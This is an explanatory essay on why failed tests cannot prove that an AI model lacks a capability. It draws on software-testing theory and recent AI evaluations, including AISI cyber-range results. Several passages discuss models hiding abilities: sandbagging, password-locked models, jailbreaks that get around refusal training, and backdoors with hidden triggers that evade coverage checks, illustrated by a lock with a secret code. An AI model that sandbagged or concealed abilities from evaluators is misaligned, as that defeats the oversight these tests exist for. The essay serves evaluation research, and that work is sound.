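# Testing whether an AI system lacks a capability

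## Why a failed test does not show that a system cannot do something

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. Companies that build large models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), give a model tasks in programming, biology or computer intrusion and record how many it completes. Some later decisions depend on finding that a model lacks a capability. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds and the precautions each one triggers. To go without those precautions, a developer has to conclude that its model falls below the threshold, a decision known as a rule-out. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 the company wrote of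 Astra, an unreleased model, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it increased testing of its safeguards.

Ruling a capability out is much harder than ruling it in. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the model did not guess or copy the answer. To show that it cannot, an evaluator would have to rule out success with every way of asking, every tool and every amount of effort that somebody might later use, but can test only a few of these. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of AI safety evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that tests can confirm a capability but cannot definitively prove its absence, which they list among the field's fundamental limits. Software engineers have worked on a closely related problem for more than fifty years.

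### When a set of tests is good enough

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the asymmetry its best-known wording when he wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of such numbers, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years. Any test that finishes in a reasonable time samples a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct by treating it as a black box and looking only at its inputs and outputs. The tester has to take its internal structure into account.

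The remark is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online essay about it, points out that a tester can rule out bugs in a function with a finite set of inputs by trying them all. This is impractical for a language model, whose input can be any text up to many pages long.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their proof requires the rule for choosing test sets to have two properties. A rule is *reliable* if a program that passes one of the test sets it allows passes all of them. It is *valid* if, for every error the program might contain, at least one of the allowed test sets exposes it. If a program passes one test set allowed by a rule with both properties, it would pass all the others because the rule is reliable.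 Because the rule is also valid, at least one of those sets would have exposed any error, so the program has none.

It is hard to know whether a rule has both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement in a program, or every path through it, is usually not enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the research that followed, reports Howden's 1976 result that no computable rule satisfies both requirements in general. Researchers turned instead to approximations that testers could use in practice.

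Those approximations are now called test adequacy criteria in the literature. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is good enough to support a stated conclusion. Zhu and colleagues write it as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s (a statement of what the program must or must not do) and a test set t. In one version, the function returns true or false, and the tester may stop when it returns true. In the other, it returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. Choosing a pass mark, say 0.9, turns the second version into the first. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, observes that testers usually leave the objective of the testing implicit. This does little harm when everyone knows that the objective is a program that works, but a good deal more when the objective is to show that a model cannot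 do something, because "cannot" has several meanings.

Meeting an adequacy criterion does not guarantee that a test set is thorough. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria*, compare such criteria to building codes. Nobody buys a house just because it is up to code, but a buyer might well avoid one that isn't. Similarly, a test set that fails a criterion has a known gap, but meeting the criterion is only some evidence of thoroughness.

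### Coverage, specifications and mutants

Most practical criteria belong to one of three families, and a program of a few lines is enough to show how they differ. A museum's ticket machine asks for a visitor's age in whole years and sets the price:

```
if age < 12:        price = 0
else if age >= 65:  price = 5
else:               price = 10
```

Coverage is the share of a listed set of items that the tests exercise. For a program, the items might be its statements or its branches (the alternative routes at each "if"). Tests with the ages 8 and 40 never run the line for older visitors. Adding the age 70 brings both statement and branch coverage to 100%. Coverage helps testers find code that no test has run, where a fault could go unnoticed, but not code that the programmer forgot to write. Pezzè and Young also warn that raising coverage is much easier than designing good tests, so coverage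 can rise without the tests getting better.

Specification-based testing derives tests from what the program is supposed to do. Suppose that children under 12 enter the museum free, visitors aged 65 and over pay 5, everyone else pays 10, and the machine must reject a negative age. The tester writes at least one test for each rule. The test for the last rule enters the age −3, and the machine issues a free ticket. Full branch coverage did not reveal this fault because the program has no branch for negative ages. The method also depends on an oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether a result counts as success or failure. Here the oracle is the price list, so nobody will dispute the outcome. The method's weakness is its reliance on the specification, since a requirement that the museum never wrote down produces no test.

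Mutation testing checks how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. One mutant of the ticket program has "age <= 12" in place of "age < 12", a second has "age > 65" in place of "age >= 65", and a third charges older visitors 6. The ages 8, 40 and 70 expose only the third mutant, because the other two give the same prices as the original at those ages. The mutation score, the share of mutants that the tests detect, is one in three, even though branch coverage is complete. Adding the ages 12 and 65 raises it to three in three. A fourth mutant, with "age <= 11" in place of "age < 12", behaves exactly like the original for whole-year ages, so no test could detect it, and testers leave such equivalent mutants out of the score. A high score is evidence that the tests would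 have caught faults like the planted ones, but it is little evidence about other kinds of fault.

All three families were developed for programs that somebody had written for a purpose, and they are mainly used to support the conclusion that a program behaves as intended. Even for that use, Zhu and colleagues found it unclear exactly how satisfying a criterion relates to the correctness of the software. An evaluator who wants to establish an inability has to rely on failures, which are harder to interpret than passes. If the machine charges 10 at the age of 12, the program has handled that case correctly. But if a model fails to break into a server, it may lack the skill, or the server may have been offline.

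### Having a capability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions that distinguish what a model does from what it can do. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or an auditor if the model possesses it but that party does not know a reasonable prompt that elicits it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from a user who has found the right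 wording by chance.

A model possesses a capability if there is a reasonable prompt under which it performs well. One such prompt is enough to show that the model has the capability, but no finite list of failures can show that it performs badly under all reasonable prompts. The gap between possessing a capability and exhibiting it also occurs in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. To study the gap under controlled conditions, they built password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

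The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a model and the performance that somebody could have drawn out. Evaluators try to close it through elicitation, which is prompting, tool-building or training meant to bring out the model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession covers only the part of the gap that a person could close by typing prompts. It leaves out what a person with access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) could add through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Whether that omission matters depends on who might get hold of the weights.

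Inability also needs to be distinguished from two other reasons why a model may not do something. The model may be able to carry out a request but refuse because its developer trained it to decline requests of that kind. Grey and Segerie would class this as propensity, the behaviour a model tends to show by default, rather than capability, what it can do when pushed to its limit. Or the model may be both able and willing, but something around it may intervene, such as a filter that blocks its answer or a monitor that closes the account. All three can look identical from outside because the harmful output does not appear. However, refusals last only until someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that new ones turn up regularly. A filter protects only while it is switched on. A real inability prevents the harm without either safeguard,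 which is why developers have been keen to base safety cases on "inability arguments", arguments that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests on a simulated network for which AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public deployment. If a model had failed with the safeguards on, AISI could not have told from that result whether the model was unable to attack the network or the safeguards had stopped it.

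### The full form of a negative claim

A negative capability claim is a claim that a system cannot do a task. A complete claim specifies the system, its tools, who is using it, how much effort they put in, the family of tasks, and the success rate it falls below. If any of these is missing, the claim is hard to test and can easily be overturned.

An evaluation from April 2026 shows how much each part matters to a claim such as "AI cannot take over a company network by itself". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of an Anthropic model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the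 whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

Whether a claim of inability holds depends on the *system* tested. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the same test, averaged 16 steps and never finished, so an evaluator with access only to that model would have recorded an inability. Even a model's name doesn't specify the system precisely enough. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. "Succeeds less than half the time" fits the older checkpoint's results but not the newer one's, though ten attempts are too few to pin down either rate.

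The *tools* in this case included network access. A model limited to a chat window could at most have written instructions for a person to follow, and an evaluator who tested it there could have truthfully reported that it did not take over anything.

The test represents an *actor* who has already got inside the network and can direct the model freely. The task would be harder for someone who still has to find a way in, and may be easier for someone who can retrain the model. Developers do not always say which actor their tests represent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' frameworks partly on whether the elicitation in their tests matches the efforts of potential attackers. It gives one framework half marks because that framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but does not connect any of them to what an attacker would do.

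*Effort* may be the part that evaluators most often set too low. Mythos Preview's performance was still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect more widely, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual amounts, and let the model submit an answer repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they allowed 10 million tokens instead of the usual 1 million or so. Scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, kept improving well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets,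 so a fixed small budget understates ability by more as models advance. The paper compares the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

Changing the *family of tasks* can also reverse the conclusion. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was unable to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation. This caution was justified, since the newer checkpoint solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Defended networks are another family of tasks. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. By December it had built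 the Zero Energy network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, that refutes the claim that its success rate is below 1%, but it is compatible with the claim that the rate is below 50%. A model with a 30% success rate has a 70% chance of failing any single attempt, so the number of attempts limits how low a rate an evaluator can claim.

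Published research often omits most of these parts. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the problem with an invented case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and ageing model, with a bare question, no tools and no web search, and its abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it cannot tell which model was tested or how. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is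 only a claim about a testing configuration. They do not say that such findings are false, since nobody has rerun the studies with stronger models.

### How a capable model comes to fail

A failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that the evaluator can exclude the other explanations. The main ones are these:

- Weak prompting: the wording or format of the request did not bring out the ability.
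- Missing tools: the model had no code interpreter, web access or other aid that a real user would have.
- Too small a budget: the attempt ran out of tokens, turns or time.
- Refusal: the model declined the task, or made only a token effort at it.
- A broken test environment: a server was down, a file was missing, or the task as set had no solution.
- A wrong judge: the oracle marked a good answer as bad.
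- Sandbagging: the model performed below its true ability on the test.

A system can also fail a test item by chance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) cautions against reading a single failed item as a capability failure, since the cause may be unstable text generation, an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer. It treats such a failure as undiagnosed and looks for failures that recur across groups of similar items.

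Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but does much less about a fault in the set-up, which will produce the same failure every time. Several small faults can also combine to cause a large loss of performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine features of a test set-up, including the model's tier, its tools and its use of reasoning. If each feature is slightly worse than the best available and preserves 90% of the model's performance, and if the losses multiply, the test measures 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what the model could have done. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, because in practice a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

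## Code coverage and neuron coverage as searches for untested behaviour

An AI system may have abilities that nobody thought to test, and its failures on other tasks don't reveal them. Software engineers have the same problem when a program contains a function that nobody asked for. Code coverage helps them look for such functions because a program has a finite number of parts, and an engineer can check off each one that the tests have run.

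### Code that no requirement explains

Most engineers measure coverage by the statements or branches their tests run. Makers of aircraft software also use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* defines a condition as a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not", and a decision as an expression made up of conditions, such as "A and B and C". To reach full MC/DC, the tests must produce both outcomes of every condition and every decision. They must also show that each condition can change its decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. For "A and B and C", four tests do this: one with all three conditions true, and three with a single condition false. In general, n conditions joined by "and" need n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes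 2^n.

DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, requires full MC/DC for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. In a 1999 survey, under an earlier edition of the standard, more than 75% of respondents said the requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive.

The order of the work matters as much as the coverage measure when engineers look for unwanted functions. They derive the tests from the written requirements, run them, and then check which code the tests reached. They must then explain any code the tests missed. According to LDRA, a supplier of testing tools, the engineers may have to add a test, change the requirements or remove dead code, which serves no purpose. They may also find deactivated code, which is meant to stay switched off in the aircraft, or a function that nobody intended.

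Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote official guidance that one purpose of coverage analysis is to "support demonstration of absence of unintended functions". If tests drawn from the requirements exercise every intended function and also reach all the code, little code is left that could contain another function. According to the guidance, this gives greater confidence but not proof. Still, it is the closest that classical testing comes to a search for unwanted abilities. The search would lose its point if engineers wrote tests from the code just to raise the coverage figure, because those tests would run the unexplained code and nobody would have to ask why it was there.

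### A lock with a second code

Suppose that an electronic lock takes eight-digit codes, and that its one requirement is to open for the owner's code and no other. The programmer has secretly added a second code:

```
if code == owner_code:       open
else if code == 73920416:    open
else:                        stay shut
```

A tester who works from the requirement tries the owner's code and some wrong ones. There are 100 million possible codes, so a million different wrong ones have only about a 1% chance of including the secret one, 73920416. But after tests with only the owner's code and one wrong code, the coverage report shows that no test has taken the middle branch. An engineer who reads that branch can find the secret code without guessing.

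The programmer could hide the second code better by merging the two checks:

```
if code == owner_code or code == 73920416:    open
else:                                         stay shut
```

The same two tests now give full statement and branch coverage. MC/DC is still incomplete, because no test has shown the effect of the second condition, and any test that does so has to enter the secret code. But a little arithmetic defeats MC/DC too:

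```
if (code - owner_code) * (code - 73920416) == 0:    open
else:                                               stay shut
```

The product is zero for either code. The decision has only one condition, which is true for the correct code and false for the wrong one, so all three kinds of coverage are 100%. Only someone who reads the program would notice the strange number.

A neural network is closer to this third version. Each of its units, or neurons, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. In a common design, it passes on the result if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Every input goes through every unit. Three units are enough to recognise a single code s:

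```
h1 = max(0, code - s + 1)
h2 = max(0, code - s)
h3 = max(0, code - s - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2 + h3
```

For the code s, the units give 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 1. For any lower code, they all give 0. For a higher code, such as s + 5, they give 6, 5 and 4, and the output is 6 − 10 + 4 = 0. A network for the lock needs three units for the owner's code, three for the secret code 73920416, and an output unit that adds the two results. The wrong code 99999999 activates all six (unless the owner's code is one of the two highest), and the owner's code activates the output unit. These two ordinary tests therefore activate every unit without anyone trying the secret code. The three units that encode it also respond to almost all of the 26 million codes above it, so a coverage report would list no inactive units. In a large trained network, a function like this may involve thousands of units,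 and an engineer could not find the number by reading a line of code.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a way of estimating how much of a network's logic a set of tests explores. For a test set T and a chosen threshold, it is

```
             number of units whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test in T
NC(T)  =     -----------------------------------------------------------------------------

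total number of units
```

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Pei and colleagues built a search for inputs that activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as the oracle, so nobody had to label the inputs by hand. The inputs it found reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs. Retraining the networks on these inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

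Later criteria measure activity more finely. One criterion in DeepGauge, a family from 2018, divides each unit's activation range on the training data into k sections and counts the sections the tests reach. Another counts the units that the tests push outside that range. Surprise adequacy compares the network's internal response to a test input with its responses to the training data.

Counting coverage more finely does not solve the problem with the lock. The first unit for the secret code takes values from 0 to about 26 million. If that range is divided into a thousand sections, each is about 26,000 wide, and ordinary codes will fill the section containing 1, the value that indicates the secret code. Counting combinations of active and inactive units would work better, since only the secret code makes the first unit positive and the other two zero. But t units have 2^t on-off combinations,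 and a layer contains a vast number of groups of t units. A tester would also struggle to distinguish combinations that no test has reached from those that no input can produce.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Coverage can also be used to grade a test set, and most of the research is about that use. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, a thousand at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Larger suites had higher coverage and detected more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple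 ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for identifying under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

Their result has little bearing on the search for unintended functions. They assumed that any mutant the developers' full test suite missed was equivalent to the original, and excluded it. This made the study feasible, but it also removed the faults that no existing test could detect, and an untested, unwanted function would behave much like one of those faults.

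Other researchers defended coverage as a measure of test suite quality. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath and colleagues argued that developers seldom choose between suites for one program and instead want to know whether the one they have is any good. Across a large set of open-source projects, they found that statement coverage predicted mutant detection better than block, branch or path coverage did. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite Dupuy and Leveson's case study of flight software, in which the extra tests needed for MC/DC found important errors in code that functional tests had not covered. Holmes later joined some of the defenders in a broader comparison of coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. Any coverage criterion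 used to look for hidden abilities should likewise be assessed by how well its test goals represent those abilities.

Neuron coverage has fared worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) took two well-known algorithms that alter inputs until a network makes a mistake, and added a term that favours inputs activating more units. In most of their configurations, test suites with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and produced outputs more biased towards certain classes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the faults found in earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial inputs, not from the high coverage that accompanied it.

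Supporters of the approach responded with new criteria. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how the units in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC breaks basic rules for a coverage measure, since adding tests can lower it and changing their order can alter it. An evaluator who ran more tests and saw coverage fall would struggle to say what remained untested.

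### Coverage criteria for language models

The most obvious obstacle to measuring neuron coverage in language models is their size. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store a model's internal activations for 8,000 queries. This made criteria that need each unit's range over all the training data impractical. Simpler criteria showed clear differences between normal queries and jailbreaks, and a detector based on them distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Such a detector can classify the queries it receives, but an evaluator cannot use it to find out which queries nobody has tried.

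Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested whether coverage responds to errors or only to new inputs. They used small open models of up to 7 billion parameters and counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as neurons. On classification tasks, 5,000 ordinary inputs that the models handled correctly already gave a neuron coverage of 0.966 to 1.000 at a threshold of 0.25. They then added either altered inputs that caused errors or similarly altered inputs that did not. The inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3% more than the others. Coverage was a better guide to the variety of a test set, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30.

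At a stricter threshold of 0.75, coverage for Llama-2 was only 0.371, leaving many units uncovered. Unlike an unexecuted line of code, a unit that stays below 0.75 still affects the output, and an engineer cannot read it to find out what it is for.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to make coverage more meaningful by counting directions in a model's activations instead of neurons. They recorded the model's middle-layer activations on 100 harmful prompts, then reduced these to 64 directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the simplest of their six criteria, a test set covers a direction if at least one prompt activates it strongly enough. Padding a test set with harmless prompts raised the average score on five neuron-level criteria by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, but raised scores on the new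 criteria by only 0.76% on the first benchmark. Scores on the new criteria also rose as the prompts covered more kinds of harm, from two categories to ten. But all 64 directions come from prompts already known to be harmful, so they may not include one for an ability unrelated to those prompts.

A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, provides a longer list to check. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. Some features never activate on a given set of prompts, much as some branches of a program never execute during testing. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines such a set of missing features and uses it to construct more varied data. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that roughly ten thousand prompts activated over 99% of the features in several first layers, but fewer in deeper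 layers, where some features are rare or effectively dead. An inactive feature could therefore indicate an untested ability or nothing at all. A more worrying error is that the list may omit an ability the model has. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that the method recovers a concept less reliably if it is absent or extremely rare in the activations used for training, which is likely to be true of an ability that appears only after an unusual prompt.

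Measuring coverage of written instructions has produced a more encouraging result. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how fully the tests of an AI-written program cover the prompt that described the task. Guiding test generation with this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than guiding it with code coverage. The prompt is a finite text that states what the program should do, and the measure assesses tests of the program, not of the model that wrote it.

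These studies judged coverage against jailbreaks, misclassified inputs, variety or faults in code, and none tested it on hidden capabilities. A direct test would take a model with a planted ability, run an ordinary set of tests that never uses that ability, and check whether the coverage report reveals the gap. The nearest evidence comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which examines language models with backdoors, behaviours that training has tied to a particular trigger. In one model, the trigger depended on the user's job, which the model had to infer from context. Detectors that look for unusual activations, much as surprise adequacy does, performed close to chance on this model, while a newer method that traces the influences on the model's output was nearly perfect. However, even the newer method was given the triggering inputs, and recognising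 them is easier than discovering that a trigger exists.

### Covering the inputs instead

An evaluator can also list the system's possible inputs instead of examining its internals. There are usually too many inputs to try, so testers often settle for t-way coverage, in which the tests include every combination of values for every set of t factors that describe an input. A compact test set with this property is called a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) states the assumption behind t-way coverage, that most failures depend on only a few factors at once.

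Hardware engineers have used covering arrays to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions to a chip that stay idle until a certain pattern of bits arrives. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, planted Trojans in an AES encryption circuit and searched for them with 128-bit inputs. Eleven tests covered all 32,512 patterns that any two bits can form, and 17,544 tests covered all 366 trillion patterns of eight bits. The tests set off the Trojan whenever they covered all patterns of at least as many bits as its trigger contained. The researchers could detect this by comparing the circuit's output with that of a trusted version.

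The guarantee holds only for short triggers. A Trojan triggered by a pattern of eight bits responds to one random input in 256, and random test sets of the same size set it off about as often as the covering arrays did, but the arrays also guarantee that no short pattern is missing. For a trigger that uses all 128 bits, full coverage would require every possible input. Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that triggers are short on the grounds that a more complex one needs extra circuitry, which standard checks would reveal. A language model's trigger could be a whole paragraph or a fact about the user, and there is no comparable reason to expect it to be short.

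Combinations of input changes can cause failures even when nobody has hidden a behaviour in the model. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models questions about images and altered the image, the wording or both. Five kinds of change to each, at four strengths, made 400 joint conditions per question, and they ran them all. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions for which they had passed every single-change test. A covering array of 25 tests achieved complete pairwise coverage, meaning it included every pair of values among the kinds and strengths of change, but it found only 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. A test order learned from other models' failures found about 80% with the same number of tests. Wan and Wang could calculate how many vulnerable questions the covering array missed only because they had run all 400 conditions.

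For capabilities, the usual list is a taxonomy of tasks, and coverage is the share of its categories that have a test. That share depends heavily on who writes the taxonomy, as two benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used show. SorryBench divides harmful requests into 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic uses 10. A set of ten prompts, one for each ORBench-Toxic category, covers all of that benchmark's categories. If each prompt belongs to only one SorryBench category, the same set covers at most 10 of the 44, or 23%.

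### The denominator problem

Coverage is the fraction of a list of items that tests have exercised, so its meaning depends on the list. To reveal an unwanted ability, the list must be complete enough to include something the ability uses, and its items must be distinct enough that ordinary tests leave at least one of those uncovered. Source code often meets both conditions, although the arithmetic version of the lock shows how it can fail the second. A network's units form a complete list, but many abilities share them. Learned features and task categories correspond more closely to abilities, but the features depend on the data used to find them, and the categories depend on what their writer thought to include. Combinations of inputs can be counted only after someone fixes the factors and their possible values, and no one has a finite set of factors that describes every useful prompt.

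An open-ended system therefore has no agreed denominator for coverage. An evaluator who adds ten categories to a taxonomy of 40 cuts coverage from 100% to 80% without changing the model or the tests. The claim that "the tests covered 95% of dangerous capabilities" means little unless the evaluator names the list and explains why it should be complete. The narrower claim that the model failed the tests in 44 named categories is checkable, but it doesn't rule out capabilities in other categories. Developers' published safety claims do provide a finite list, and an evaluator can count how many of them have a corresponding test.

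## Testing the safety claims in two system cards

Developers usually release a large model with a system card, a document that describes the model's behaviour and the tests they ran on it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety claims in two system cards as specifications and looks for replies that contradict them. Its method, LEST, builds on specification-based testing, which software engineers developed for programs with much more exact requirements.

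### From a specification to a test

A tester who works from a specification usually starts by dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then tests at least one input from each class. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, state the underlying assumption that a correct result for one member of a class gives confidence in the results for the others. Their example is a program that sorts a list. From experience of likely errors, a tester might divide lists by length into those with 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100 items. A tester who knows that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 might also try lists just below, at and above that length. If the program treats inputs in the same class differently, the chosen test can miss an error.

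The tester then combines the classes into test cases. For a command that searches a file for a piece of text, Ostrand and Balcer list seven properties of the input, each with two to four classes. This gives 4 × 3^5 × 2 = 1,944 combinations before the tester removes the impossible ones. Reading a specification this closely also exposes its faults. Ostrand and Balcer warn that specifications in ordinary language are often incomplete, ambiguous or self-contradictory, so the tester frequently has to ask the writer what a sentence means.

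Finally, each test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is correct. Anyone can check that the sorting program's output has the same items in the right order. For many other programs, nobody knows the right answer or has a practical way to work it out. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs. A metamorphic relation describes how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. For instance, adding a road to a map should never make a route planner's answer longer, and a tester can check this without knowing the shortest route. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a language model labels a text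 as positive or negative.

A tester can apply one relation to any number of generated inputs without labelling any of them, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes as the method's main attraction. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models with only 36 relations. However, such a relation checks only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

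### "Shall" and "shall not"

Engineers often phrase requirements as things a system "shall" or "shall not" do. A museum's ticket machine shall let children under 12 in free, and it shall not issue a free ticket to an adult. Greve (2019), in *Model-Based Grey-Box Fuzzing*, writes the two kinds in logical form:

```
shall:       for every input x, good(x)
shall not:   there is no input x with bad(x)
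             (in other words, for every input x, not bad(x))
```

Both "shall" and "shall not" requirements are claims about every input, but a test samples only some inputs. A "shall" requirement usually specifies a situation and the result that should follow, so the tester knows what to enter, while a "shall not" requirement specifies only the forbidden result. The tester has to work out what might lead to that result, such as an adult who types 7 or a power cut halfway through a sale. *Effectively Defining "Shall Not" Requirements* (Voas and Laplante, 2010) therefore treats negative requirements as hazards that engineers must discover through "hazard mining".

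Dividing inputs into classes is also less reassuring here, because a single odd member of a class may produce the forbidden result, as the secret code did in the electronic lock. Greve describes an ideal solution, a "bad-guy" function that always returns the worst possible input. If the requirement holds for that input, it holds for all inputs. Nobody has such a function for a language model, so evaluators try many variations and hope the worst cases are among them.

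### How LEST turns claims into tests

Moshood and colleagues used the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They limited the study to three subjects: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the relevant sections. Three researchers independently decided which ones made a claim about the model, and they kept 56.

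The researchers next asked whether someone who can only send prompts and read replies could get evidence about each claim. They found that this was possible for 29 claims. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider could not reproduce, six concerned a component, such as a filter, in isolation, and three were claims that no prompt could objectively settle.

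To find tests for the 29 claims, the researchers selected 97 prompts from SorryBench, the benchmark with 44 categories of harmful requests. A prompt counted as a test of a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the reply would be evidence about that claim, so a prompt about self-harm did not automatically count for every claim about self-harm. Seventeen of the 29 claims had at least one such prompt, and this fraction measures how much of the list the prompts cover. Ammann and Black (1999), in *A Specification-Based Coverage Metric to Evaluate Test Sets*, had earlier proposed measuring the coverage of conventional software tests against a specification.

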